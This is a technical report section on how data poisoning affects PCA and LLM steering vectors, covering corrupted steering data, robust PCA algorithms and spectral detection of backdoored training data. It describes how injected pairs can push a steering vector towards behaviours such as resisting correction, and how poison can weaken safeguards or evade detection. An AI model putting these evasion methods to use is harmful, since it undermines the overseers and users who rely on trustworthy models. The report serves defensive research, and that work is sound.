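Suppose the horizontal axis represents the behaviour we want and the vertical axis represents another behaviour. Of 100 pairs, half have the difference (3, 1) and half have (3, −1), so the mean difference is (3, 0). If the method does not subtract the mean, the first principal component is also horizontal, because the average squared values are 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. If it does subtract the mean, the horizontal variance is zero and the first component is vertical, at right angles to the behaviour we want.

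Now an attacker changes 20 of the pairs, ten of each kind. The table shows how far each vector turns towards the vertical axis.

| New difference in the 20 pairs | Mean of all pairs | Turn of the mean | Turn of the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, (0, 0) | (2.4, 0) | 0° | 0° |
| Positive and negative texts swapped | (1.8, 0) | 0° | 0° |
| (0, 3) | (2.4, 0.6) | 14° | 0° |
| (0, 6) | (2.4, 1.2) | 27° | 90° |
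| (3, 3) | (3, 0.6) | 11° | 15° |
| (−3, 3) | (1.8, 0.6) | 18° | 15° the other way |

Swapping a share ε of the pairs multiplies the mean by 1 − 2ε but does not change its direction. Swapping has no effect on the principal component, because d and −d contribute the same amount to the covariance matrix. The labels still give the component the correct sign as long as most of them are right.

Pairs whose differences are at right angles to the wanted behaviour turn the mean gradually. They don't change the principal component until they supply enough variance to replace it, like the points on the vertical axis in the first example of this report. Scaling each difference to length 1 removes the advantage of long differences, so the pairs at (0, 6) would then need to make up more than 44 per cent of the data to replace the component.

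In the last row, pairs at (−3, 3) pull the mean towards themselves, but they affect PCA as if they were at (3, −3), so the PCA direction turns away from (−3, 3).

### Experiments with three kinds of corruption

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested how much corruption the mean can tolerate. They used three small open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, and six behaviours:

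- coordinating with other AI systems
- preferring immediate rewards
- seeking power
- seeking wealth
- trying to survive
- resisting correction

Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing it. The main metric was how much the model favoured the answer showing the behaviour, measured on logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities. The researchers tuned the steering strength on clean data and kept it fixed after that.

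In a first test, the researchers placed outliers directly among the activations to turn the steering vector by a chosen angle. The outliers made up 30 per cent of the data. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but the results varied widely between runs. The researchers concluded that steering works with any direction within a certain cone around the original.

They then corrupted the texts themselves. In random corruption, they replaced pairs with sentences made of random characters. This had little effect on most behaviours, even when they replaced 40 per cent of the pairs. The vector became shorter but its direction hardly changed, as in the first row of the table.

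Mislabelling, which swapped the positive and negative texts in a pair, considerably weakened steering for most behaviours once it affected more than 20 per cent of the pairs. The vector again kept its direction but became shorter, this time by much more. By the formula above, swapping 30 per cent of the pairs leaves 40 per cent of the length, while replacing them with pairs that have no consistent difference leaves 70 per cent. Much of the damage therefore comes from keeping the steering strength fixed. Anderson and colleagues note that mislabelling would barely affect a user who adjusts the strength afterwards.

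The most harmful kind, coordinated corruption, replaced pairs with examples of one of the other five behaviours. Its effect depended on the cosine similarity between the two behaviours' clean vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction had a similarity of −0.67. Adding examples of resisting correction to the data for coordinating with other AIs weakened coordination and raised the model's score on resisting correction.

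If both clean vectors have length 1 and 30 per cent of the pairs come from the second behaviour, the mean turns by 24 degrees. Its component along the intended direction falls from 1 to 0.5, and its component along the unwanted direction goes from −0.67 to −0.17. The corrupted vector therefore suppresses the unwanted behaviour much less than the clean one did, which can raise the score for that behaviour even if the vector does not promote it.

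When the injected behaviour was similar to the intended one, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Seeking power had a similarity of 0.80 with coordinating with other AIs and 0.77 with seeking wealth. Injecting examples of a similar behaviour sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour, but it still pushed the model towards the injected one.

Overall, steering withstood corruption of up to 10 to 20 per cent of the pairs but could change greatly beyond that. Results were mostly similar across the three models, although in a few cases the injected behaviour appeared in the Llama model but not in the two larger ones.

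### How far robust means helped

Anderson and colleagues also replaced the means of the positive and negative texts with robust estimates. The best method, by Lee and Valiant, gives less weight to records far from the centre. It had almost no effect on clean data. With random corruption of up to 30 per cent, its results were indistinguishable from those of a vector computed from the genuine pairs alone. It also nearly matched that vector under mislabelling, except at 40 per cent, mainly by restoring the steering vector's length. When the injected behaviour was opposed to the intended one, the method removed most of the harm to both behaviours.

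The estimator was much less reliable when the behaviours were similar. In one test, the researchers corrupted data on seeking wealth with examples of seeking power. The estimator gave injected records more weight than genuine ones, and the resulting vector was closer to the unwanted behaviour than the vector from the ordinary mean.

Three other robust estimators did worse, and most of their results were almost identical to the ordinary mean of the corrupted data. One often found no outliers. The researchers suspect that the activations do not follow the normal distribution these methods assume, and that there are too few records for so many variables. But with ten times as much data (8,068 training pairs), corruption did about as much damage, and the Lee–Valiant method again removed only part of it.

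### Which results apply to principal components

All of these experiments used the difference of means, so conclusions about PCA have to come from the algebra. The cone of workable directions should matter for any steering vector, however the user computes it. Examples of a similar behaviour should also turn a principal component towards themselves, as the pairs at (3, 3) do in the table.

The results on length do not apply to PCA, because a principal component always has length 1. Mislabelling should also do little harm to a version of PCA that reverses signs or subtracts midpoints. For opposed behaviours, the table suggests that the component turns away from the injected behaviour and may suppress it more strongly, which is the opposite of the experimental result. A robust mean does not protect PCA, because the component depends on the covariance matrix.

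### Uneven examples

A steering vector can also be misleading when every example is genuine, as the plots in population genetics were. Xenos and colleagues computed vectors for ten concepts, first from examples on a natural mix of topics and then from equally large sets in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one group of topics. The score of a vector based on means fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Its cosine similarity with the direction of the overrepresented topic was 0.849, an angle of 32 degrees, so the vector mostly represented the topic.

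Their remedy uses eigenvectors. For each concept they compute S, a covariance matrix measured from the centre of all the concepts instead of the concept's own mean. For the target concept they then form

S(target) − r·(average S of the other concepts),

where r sets the weight of the second term. They keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and remove from the steering vector everything outside the subspace these span. If the other concepts vary a lot along the topic direction, its eigenvalue is low and the method drops it. With the uneven data, the filtered vector scored 0.543, or 88 per cent of its score with balanced data, without any topic labels.

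This should not stop an attacker who adds a pattern only to the target's examples. The pattern would increase the target's variation but not that of the other concepts, so the method would probably keep it.

### Using shared steering data

In the experiments by Anderson and colleagues, 20 per cent corruption meant that 160 of the 800 training pairs were corrupted. Many users work with far fewer pairs. Zou and colleagues typically use between 5 and 128, so 20 per cent may be just one pair. A small set is easier to read through, but one bad contributor can supply a large part of it.

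A user who tests a steering vector only for its advertised behaviour may miss a second behaviour introduced by corrupted data, because the advertised one may still work almost as well as before. General ability tests do not help much, since corrupted vectors hardly changed the models' scores on a short test of knowledge in many subjects. A better check is to test for unrelated behaviours as well, and to compare vectors computed from different contributors' data.

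The limit of 10 to 20 per cent may also not hold against a skilled attacker, because the injected pairs were ordinary examples of another behaviour and nobody had adapted them to do the most damage or to get past a robust estimator. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) show that someone can corrupt shared steering data so that the direction also weakens a model's safeguards.

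### Reading a direction as a concept

Researchers often treat a steering direction as the model's representation of a concept such as honesty. This is risky when the data are corrupted, because the direction may also contain a second concept. In the two-dimensional example, replacing 20 pairs with pairs at (0, 3) turns the mean by 14 degrees. A text with activations (0, 10), which shows only the unwanted behaviour, then scores 2.4 along this direction instead of 0.

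Even clean data may not identify a unique direction. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) computed a mean difference and a principal component for each of five traits in two models. The cosine similarity between the vectors in each pair ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. Yet classifiers' ratings of the traits in the steered texts differed only slightly, by less than 0.27 standard deviations. They attribute this to the many directions that later layers ignore, and conclude that a vector's effect on behaviour does not show that it represents a concept.

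The conclusion is sound, but the vectors were not interchangeable. The researchers also added a vector at right angles to the steering vector. In Qwen2.5 3B, this changed the logits 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering had, but hardly changed the trait ratings. Two vectors can therefore produce the same ratings for the trait a user measures and still affect the output differently.

### Steering that fails on clean data

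Steering often fails even without corrupted data, so it is hard to blame corruption for a bad result. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested mean vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour. Different ways of writing the prompts gave vectors with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, though the vectors worked about equally well. In a thesis on the same problem, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) argues that a single straight direction is too simple to capture many behaviours.

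Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that steer well, so their limits may not hold for behaviours that are harder to steer. When a behaviour barely responds to a clean vector, a smaller error in the vector is enough to remove the effect.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Checking for this agreement could also reveal some corruption, because the difference for a swapped pair points roughly the opposite way from the rest. But the differences may also disagree because the behaviour has no single direction in the model, and corrupt examples of a similar behaviour may agree with the rest well enough to pass the check.

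## PCA algorithms that tolerate corrupted records

ANTIDOTE had no guarantee against an attacker who knew its method, but newer PCA algorithms limit the damage from any attack that replaces a small share of the records. Similar methods can also find poisoned examples in the training data of neural networks.

### Corrupted entries and corrupted records

"Robust PCA" refers to two different problems. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, consider a table in which some individual entries are wrong. In a surveillance video, for instance, each frame is a record and each pixel a variable. The background hardly changes, so the frames would lie close to a low-dimensional subspace if passers-by did not cover some of the pixels.

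Candès and colleagues split the observed table into L + S, where the records in L lie in a low-dimensional subspace and S is mostly zeros. For a table with n rows and n columns, they choose the split that minimises

(sum of the singular values of L) + (1/√n)·(sum of the absolute entries of S).

Both terms work like LASSO's penalty, setting many singular values of L and many entries of S to exactly zero. The researchers prove that the method recovers L exactly with high probability, even if a constant share of the entries is wrong by any amount. The proof assumes that the components spread their weight over many variables and records, and that the wrong entries are at random positions.

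An attacker would not pick entries at random. Candès and colleagues cite a guarantee by Chandrasekaran and others that holds wherever the wrong entries are, but it tolerates far fewer of them. In a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns and a four-dimensional subspace, it covers at most four wrong entries per column. If the attacker overwrites a whole record, no method can restore it, because the record has no correct entries left to infer the others from.

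Poisoning usually involves whole records. *Thresholding based Efficient Outlier Robust PCA* (Cherapanamjeri, Jain and Netrapalli, 2017) assumes that the genuine records lie in or near an r-dimensional subspace, as in the robust principal component regression described earlier. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the subspace and removing suspicious records. It removes records that lie far from the estimated subspace. A large enough outlier can pass this test by pulling a component into line with itself, so the algorithm also removes records with unusually large coordinates along the estimated components.

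This method takes little longer than ordinary PCA. Without noise, it is guaranteed to recover the subspace almost exactly if the share of corrupted records is at most 1/(128μ²r). Here r is the dimension of the subspace, and μ is 1 if all genuine records influence the components equally and larger if some have more influence. For a five-dimensional subspace with μ = 1, the limit is 0.16 per cent. Recovery is impossible for some datasets when the share exceeds 1/(μ²r), which is 20 per cent in this example. The guarantee does not cover shares between these two limits.

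### The strong contamination model

Other recent results allow the genuine records to vary in every direction. They assume the near-worst-case attacker introduced earlier, who inspects all the records and replaces up to a fraction ε < 1/2 of them with any values. Diakonikolas and colleagues call this the strong contamination model. The genuine records come from an unknown distribution, and the algorithm does not know which records are false.

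The model covers injected records, replaced records and selective deletion. It does not cover small changes to every record, such as the attack that made an elongated cloud of points round. It also does not cover network chaff if the attacker adds traffic in half of the time slots.

An attacker can do considerable damage by deleting records, without creating any outliers. In normally distributed data, the most extreme 5 per cent of records along a direction account for 28 per cent of the variance along it, and the most extreme 1 per cent account for 8.5 per cent. The attacker can remove this variance by replacing those records with zeros. The loss is roughly proportional to ε·log(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of records replaced. This expression, which also appears in the guarantees for robust PCA, equals 0.15 for 5 per cent and 0.046 for 1 per cent.

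### How filtering works

Suppose the genuine records have mean 0 and variance 1 along some direction, and an attacker places a share ε of the data at distance a from that mean. The overall mean moves to εa. Measured from there, the genuine records are centred at −εa and the poison lies at (1 − ε)a. Adding the contributions of the two groups gives a variance of

(1 − ε)(1 + ε²a²) + ε(1 − ε)²a² = (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)a².

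With ε = 0.05 and a = 10, the mean moves by only 0.5, but the variance rises to 5.7. The poisoned records are 5 per cent of the data but contribute 79 per cent of this variance.

Poison that promotes a false direction has to add variance along it, and PCA finds the direction with the most variance. The defender can therefore use PCA to find the direction and then check whether its variance is genuine. Checking a single direction is easy, and filtering this way avoids ANTIDOTE's search through many directions. In the example, the variance estimated from the MAD, ANTIDOTE's measure of spread, is about 1.13 instead of 5.7.

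Jambulapati, Li and Tian (2020), in *Robust Sub-Gaussian Principal Component Analysis and Width-Independent Schatten Packing*, turn this idea into an algorithm that starts with equal weights for all records:

1. Find the direction u with the largest weighted variance.
2. Estimate the genuine variance along u by a method that a few records cannot distort.
3. If the estimate is nearly as large as the weighted variance, return u.
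4. Otherwise, take the records farthest from the centre along u until their weights add up to 2ε of the total. Reduce their weights and go back to step 1.

If s is a record's squared position along u and s_max is the largest such value, the record's new weight is

old weight × (1 − s/s_max).

In the example, every poisoned record has a squared position of 100. If no genuine record lies farther out, the poisoned records lose all their weight in one pass. The genuine records that the filter also selects have an average squared position of about 5.5, so they lose about 5.5 per cent of their weight.

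Under this rule, the poisoned and genuine records each lose weight in proportion to their contribution to the variance. Jambulapati and colleagues prove that whenever the algorithm continues, the poison among the selected records contributes more variance than the genuine records do, and so loses more weight. Since the poison has at most a share ε of the weight to lose, the genuine records lose less than ε in total, which is too little to remove any direction in which they vary strongly.

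It follows that the final direction, u, captures almost as much genuine variance as the true first component. The weighted variance along u is at least as large as along the true first component, where most of the genuine variance remains, and the check in step 3 ensures that nearly all the variance along u is genuine.

The proof assumes that the genuine records have mean zero. If they don't, the defender can pair the records and use the difference within each pair, which weakens the guarantee only by a constant factor.

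An attacker can slow the filter down by spreading the poison over many directions, so that each pass removes very little and the algorithm may need about d passes for d variables. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this by multiplying a random direction by the covariance matrix many times, which stretches it most along the directions with the largest variance. If two eigenvalues are 5.7 and 5.5 and the rest are 1, ten multiplications enlarge the parts along the first two eigenvectors at least 25 million times more than the others. The result is a mixture of the two, so a single pass can catch poison along either. Because the starting direction is random, the attacker cannot place the poison at right angles to the result.

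### Guarantees and costs

If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the genuine covariance matrix Σ, the algorithms guarantee that

uᵀΣu ≥ (1 − γ)λ₁,

where γ is the largest possible share of the variance lost. The table compares three algorithms, leaving out constant factors and, for running times, logarithms.

| Algorithm | Loss γ | Running time | Condition on the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jambulapati and colleagues, filter (2020) | ε·log(1/ε) | nd²/ε | None |
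| Jambulapati and colleagues, faster version (2020) | √(ε·log(1/ε)·log d) | nd/ε^4.5 + ndt/ε^1.5 | At most t are close to the largest |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) | ε·log(1/ε) | nd/ε² | None |

All three assume that the data are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values in any direction, measured relative to the variance in that direction, are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

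The loss in the faster 2020 version grows with the number of variables. With 1,000 variables and 1 per cent corruption, it is 0.56 before constants, compared with 0.046 for the other two. At 5 per cent corruption it exceeds 1, so the algorithm guarantees nothing. The 2023 algorithm is fast and accurate, but it takes longer than ordinary PCA. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, a standard method reaches the same accuracy on clean data in time of about nd/√ε. With ε at 5 per cent, the robust algorithm takes roughly 90 times as long, ignoring constants and logarithms.

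Its guarantee also requires at least a constant times d/ε² records. With the Abilene traffic data's 54 variables (d) and 5 per cent corruption (ε), d/ε² is 21,600, more than ten times the 2,016 records in a week. Even with clean data, an estimate this accurate needs almost as many records, so the attack is not the main reason for the requirement. Estimating the whole covariance matrix robustly and then applying PCA would be worse, since the known efficient methods need about d² records.

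Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a version that reads each record once and uses about d/ε memory, because it stores only the directions and cut-offs of its filters. In this version, the attacker corrupts the distribution in advance, without inspecting the sample.

These theorems don't specify the constants in their bounds. An analyst whose data are 5 per cent corrupted knows that the loss is at most some multiple of 0.15, but not whether that multiple is 1 or 10.

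### When the direction can still move

The guarantees limit the loss of variance, which limits the rotation only if the eigengap is wide enough. As in the earlier two-variable example, a rotation by θ costs at least (λ₁ − λ₂)·sin²θ of the variance, so the guarantee implies

sin²θ ≤ γλ₁ / (λ₁ − λ₂).

Suppose γ is 0.15. With variances of 4 and 1, as in this report's first example, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the rotation is at most 26.6 degrees. With variances of 1.1 and 1, the right-hand side is 1.65, so the guarantee does not limit the rotation.

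No algorithm can reliably identify the first component when the top two variances are close and an attacker can replace some of the records. If the data are normally distributed with variances of 1.1 and 1, replacing about 3 per cent of the records can make the data look like a sample with the two variances swapped. Nothing in the data then shows which component was originally first. Choosing the wrong one reduces the captured variance by at most 9 per cent, but it can completely mislead someone who interprets the direction.

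### More than one component

To find k components, an analyst can run a robust algorithm that finds one, remove that direction from the data, and repeat. Jambulapati, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions*, prove that if each run loses at most a share γ of the largest variance in any remaining direction, the k directions together lose at most the same share γ of the variance that the best k directions would capture. With the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, finding k components this way takes about k times as long as finding one.

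The total variance captured can be high even when a weak component is lost. Suppose the variances along three components are 90, 10 and 0, the analyst keeps two, and γ is 0.15. The first run may return a direction tilted by 22.8 degrees from the first component towards the third, which captures a variance of 76.5. The perpendicular direction in the same plane has a variance of 13.5, more than the second component's 10, so the next run returns it. Together the two directions capture 90 out of 100, which satisfies the guarantee, but they miss the second component entirely, so the largest principal angle is 90 degrees.

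The 2024 paper also studies closeness to the true subspace directly. By this measure, repeated removal loses little accuracy under certain conditions on the eigenvalues and the required precision. Outside these conditions, the errors can grow, even with two components in three dimensions.

The paper also covers data with more extreme values than a sub-Gaussian distribution allows. If the data meet a condition on their fourth moments, the loss is proportional to √ε instead of ε·log(1/ε). For 5 per cent corruption, that is 0.22 instead of 0.15, ignoring constant factors.

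### PCA across several parties

Federated PCA lets hospitals or companies compute shared components without pooling their records. Each party analyses its own data and sends a summary to a central server. A malicious party can send a false summary without altering any data.

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing*, Singh and Vaswani (2023) assume that the malicious parties know everyone's data and the algorithm, and work together. In their method, Subspace-Median, each party sends the directions that span its subspace, and the server looks for the median of these subspaces. The method tolerates up to 40 per cent malicious parties.

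The server converts each subspace into the matrix that projects records onto it. This matrix is the same for u and −u, which describe the same line, whereas a median of the directions themselves would treat them as opposites. The server then takes the spatial median of these matrices, as ANTIDOTE did with traffic records. A minority of false matrices can move this median only a limited distance.

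With d variables and r components, each party needs on the order of d·r records. Singh and Vaswani analysed an alternative, a robust version of a standard iterative method for PCA, which needs on the order of d²r² records. For 1,000 variables and five components, that is 5,000 records compared with 25 million, ignoring constant factors.

The method assumes that all honest parties draw their data from the same distribution, so a hospital with unusual patients might look malicious. It also works best when the poisoned records are concentrated in a few parties. If 5 per cent of the records in every hospital are poisoned in the same way, all the subspaces rotate in the same direction, and so does their median. To prevent this, each party would have to filter its own records first.

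### Splitting the data into blocks

A single analyst can also divide a dataset into random blocks. In *The ϕ-PCA Framework*, Hung, Jou and colleagues (2025) split n records into about √n blocks, compute a covariance matrix for each, and combine the matrices with a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of ordinary numbers is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, so one very large value has little effect. If one of 20 blocks has a variance of 1,000,000 along some direction and the others have a variance of 1, the arithmetic mean is about 50,000 but the harmonic mean is about 1.05.

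On clean data with a fixed number of variables, the method is as accurate as ordinary PCA in large samples. Many older robust methods lose accuracy because they give less weight to genuine records far from the centre.

Hung and colleagues simulated 400 records with 200 variables and a ten-dimensional subspace. When 5 per cent of the records were extreme outliers, the harmonic-mean method recovered the subspace from its first ten components, while ordinary PCA needed about 30 components, and about 50 when 10 per cent were outliers. They also added noise to up to 30 per cent of the images of a handwritten digit. The harmonic-mean method still reconstructed clean test images well, while ordinary PCA blurred them and eventually failed to reproduce the digit 1 at all.

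The outliers in the simulation pointed in different directions, which suits this method because each direction then affects only one block. An attacker would put them all on the same line. With 5 per cent poison in 20 blocks of 20 records, only about seven blocks would be clean, and very distant poison could nearly triple the harmonic mean. With 10,000 records in 100 blocks, a typical block would contain five poisoned records, and on average fewer than one block would be clean. The theory assumes that all the outliers fall into one block, so it does not cover an attacker who poisons a fixed share of the data.

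### Sparse components

Sparse PCA gives many variables a weight of zero, so it selects features as well as directions. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) derives a version called AdvPCA from a hypothetical attack. The attack shifts each record's position along a component by up to δ times the sum of the component's absolute weights, and AdvPCA minimises the largest reconstruction error the attack can cause. Larger weights allow larger shifts, so the algorithm sets many weights to zero.

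The researchers tested AdvPCA on 504 wheat lines with 55,067 genetic markers. With 25 components, it reconstructed held-out data about as well as ordinary PCA and two other sparse methods, while using fewer markers per component.

Vävinggren and colleagues stress that AdvPCA is not meant to resist outliers, despite the word "robust" in their title. It starts from the ordinary principal components, so poisoning that changes those components can also change which markers it selects. An analyst who suspects poisoning would need to filter the records first.

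### Finding poisoned training examples

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label. A neural network trained on them classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns the false label to any image with the mark. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the poisoned images with PCA:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
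2. For each label, record the activations of a late layer for every image with that label.
3. Subtract their mean and find the first principal component.
4. Score each image by its squared position along this component.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, half as many again as the largest number of poisoned images expected.
6. Train a new network on the rest.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, using 250 or 500 poisoned images. The method often removed all of them. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the share of marked test images that received the false label from 74 to 2 per cent. For a network trained on clean data, that share was 1.2 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92 and 93 per cent.

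The poison created a new first component and moved the old ones down a place. For images of birds alone, the first three singular values were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After the researchers added marked images of planes labelled as birds, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130.

The method did not work on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between images hide the small mark. The network makes the mark easier to detect because the mark reliably predicts the label. Measuring each image's distance from the mean was also not enough, because the distances for clean and poisoned images overlapped considerably.

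A more recent system, *SCRUB-FL* (2026), has each party in federated training compute similar scores on its own data. This can help an honest party that has unknowingly collected poisoned examples, but a malicious party could skip the check.

### When the trace is too weak

By the variance formula, poison at distance a adds ε(1 − ε)a² to the variance. If neither the poison nor the clean data varies along the line between their means, that line becomes the first component only when the added variance exceeds the clean data's largest variance. The distance a must then be more than 4.6 times the clean data's largest standard deviation for 5 per cent poison, and 10 times for 1 per cent. Tran and colleagues require a distance of √(6/ε) standard deviations to guarantee that the scores separate nearly all the poison from the clean data, which is 11 for 5 per cent and 24 for 1 per cent.

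*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that some attacks on models of program code always succeeded with only 1 per cent of the training data poisoned.

SPECTRE can find poison that is not in the first component. It robustly estimates the covariance matrix of the genuine records, then rescales the data so that these records have a variance of about 1 in every direction. Suppose the genuine variance is 25 along one direction and 1 along another, and poison raises the second to 5.7. PCA on the original data picks the first direction, but after rescaling the variances are 1 and 5.7, so PCA picks the poisoned direction.

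The rescaling must use the robust estimate, because the ordinary covariance matrix would divide the poisoned variance by 5.7 and give both directions equal variance. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives an example in which rescaling by the ordinary covariance matrix, or not rescaling at all, makes the filter remove genuine records instead of poisoned ones.

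Other attacks leave too little separation between the groups. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of them were poisoned. At best, it found almost half of the poisoned images for one pair. SPECTRE also gave inconsistent results in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), where the attack poisons the process of condensing a large training set into a small synthetic one.

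Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, explain why an effective mark can be almost invisible in the covariance matrix. If X is the clean data table, the poisoned one is

X + α·u·vᵀ,

where v is the direction of the mark, α its strength, and u a list with a one for each poisoned record and a zero for every other. This rank-one change adds ε(1 − ε)α² to the variance along v, which is very little if both ε and α are small.

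Suppose a linear regression learns random labels of +1 and −1 from pure noise with variance 1, using 60,000 records and 784 variables, the size of a common dataset of handwritten digits. An attacker adds a mark of strength 3 to 1 per cent of the records, all originally labelled −1, and changes their labels to +1. A direct calculation shows that about 76 per cent of new records with the mark receive a positive prediction, compared with 50 per cent before the attack. The attack raises the variance in the direction of the mark by only 0.09. A standard result on random matrices shows that such an increase produces a separate large eigenvalue only if it exceeds √(784/60,000) ≈ 0.11, so PCA cannot pick out the mark.

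Granziol and Flynn propose examining the trained model instead. They compute the input Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the prediction error as the input changes. In linear regression with one outcome, this matrix is proportional to w·wᵀ, where w is the list of learned weights, so it reflects what the model has learned about the mark. In a test on handwritten digits, poisoning substantially raised the matrix's largest eigenvalue but hardly changed the corresponding matrix for the weights, which in linear regression is proportional to the covariance matrix of the inputs. The researchers call their detection algorithms preliminary.

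### Honest minorities

A filter uses only positions and weights, so it cannot distinguish poison from a small group of genuine records that differ from the rest. If 5 per cent of the people in a medical dataset have a rare condition and lie at distance 10 from the others, they raise the variance to 5.7, as the poison did in the example. The filter gives them no weight, and the resulting components may describe them badly. In population genetics, it could remove the small groups that uneven sampling already makes hard to see.

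Tran and colleagues partly tested this problem by combining cats and dogs into one class called "pets". The method still found every poisoned image in that class. But cats and dogs each made up half of the class, so the test does not show what happens to a group that makes up only 5 per cent.

Their method also removes images from classes that contain no poison. If the defender expects up to 250 poisoned images per class, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. When only one class is poisoned, at least 3,500 of these are genuine. Overall accuracy did not fall, but a loss confined to rare kinds of image would barely change it. The filter of Jambulapati and colleagues is less prone to removing genuine records, because it stops once genuine variance accounts for the variance it measures. This protects clean sub-Gaussian data, but not data in which a minority of genuine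 records lies far from the rest.

A smaller ε protects minorities better but lets more poison through. This tradeoff is especially hard when the poison resembles genuine records, as in the steering experiments, where a robust estimator gave some injected examples more weight than genuine ones. A defender can instead treat the filter's output as a list of records to investigate. Checking where those records came from, or comparing them with a trusted sample of the same group, uses information that the covariance matrix does not contain.
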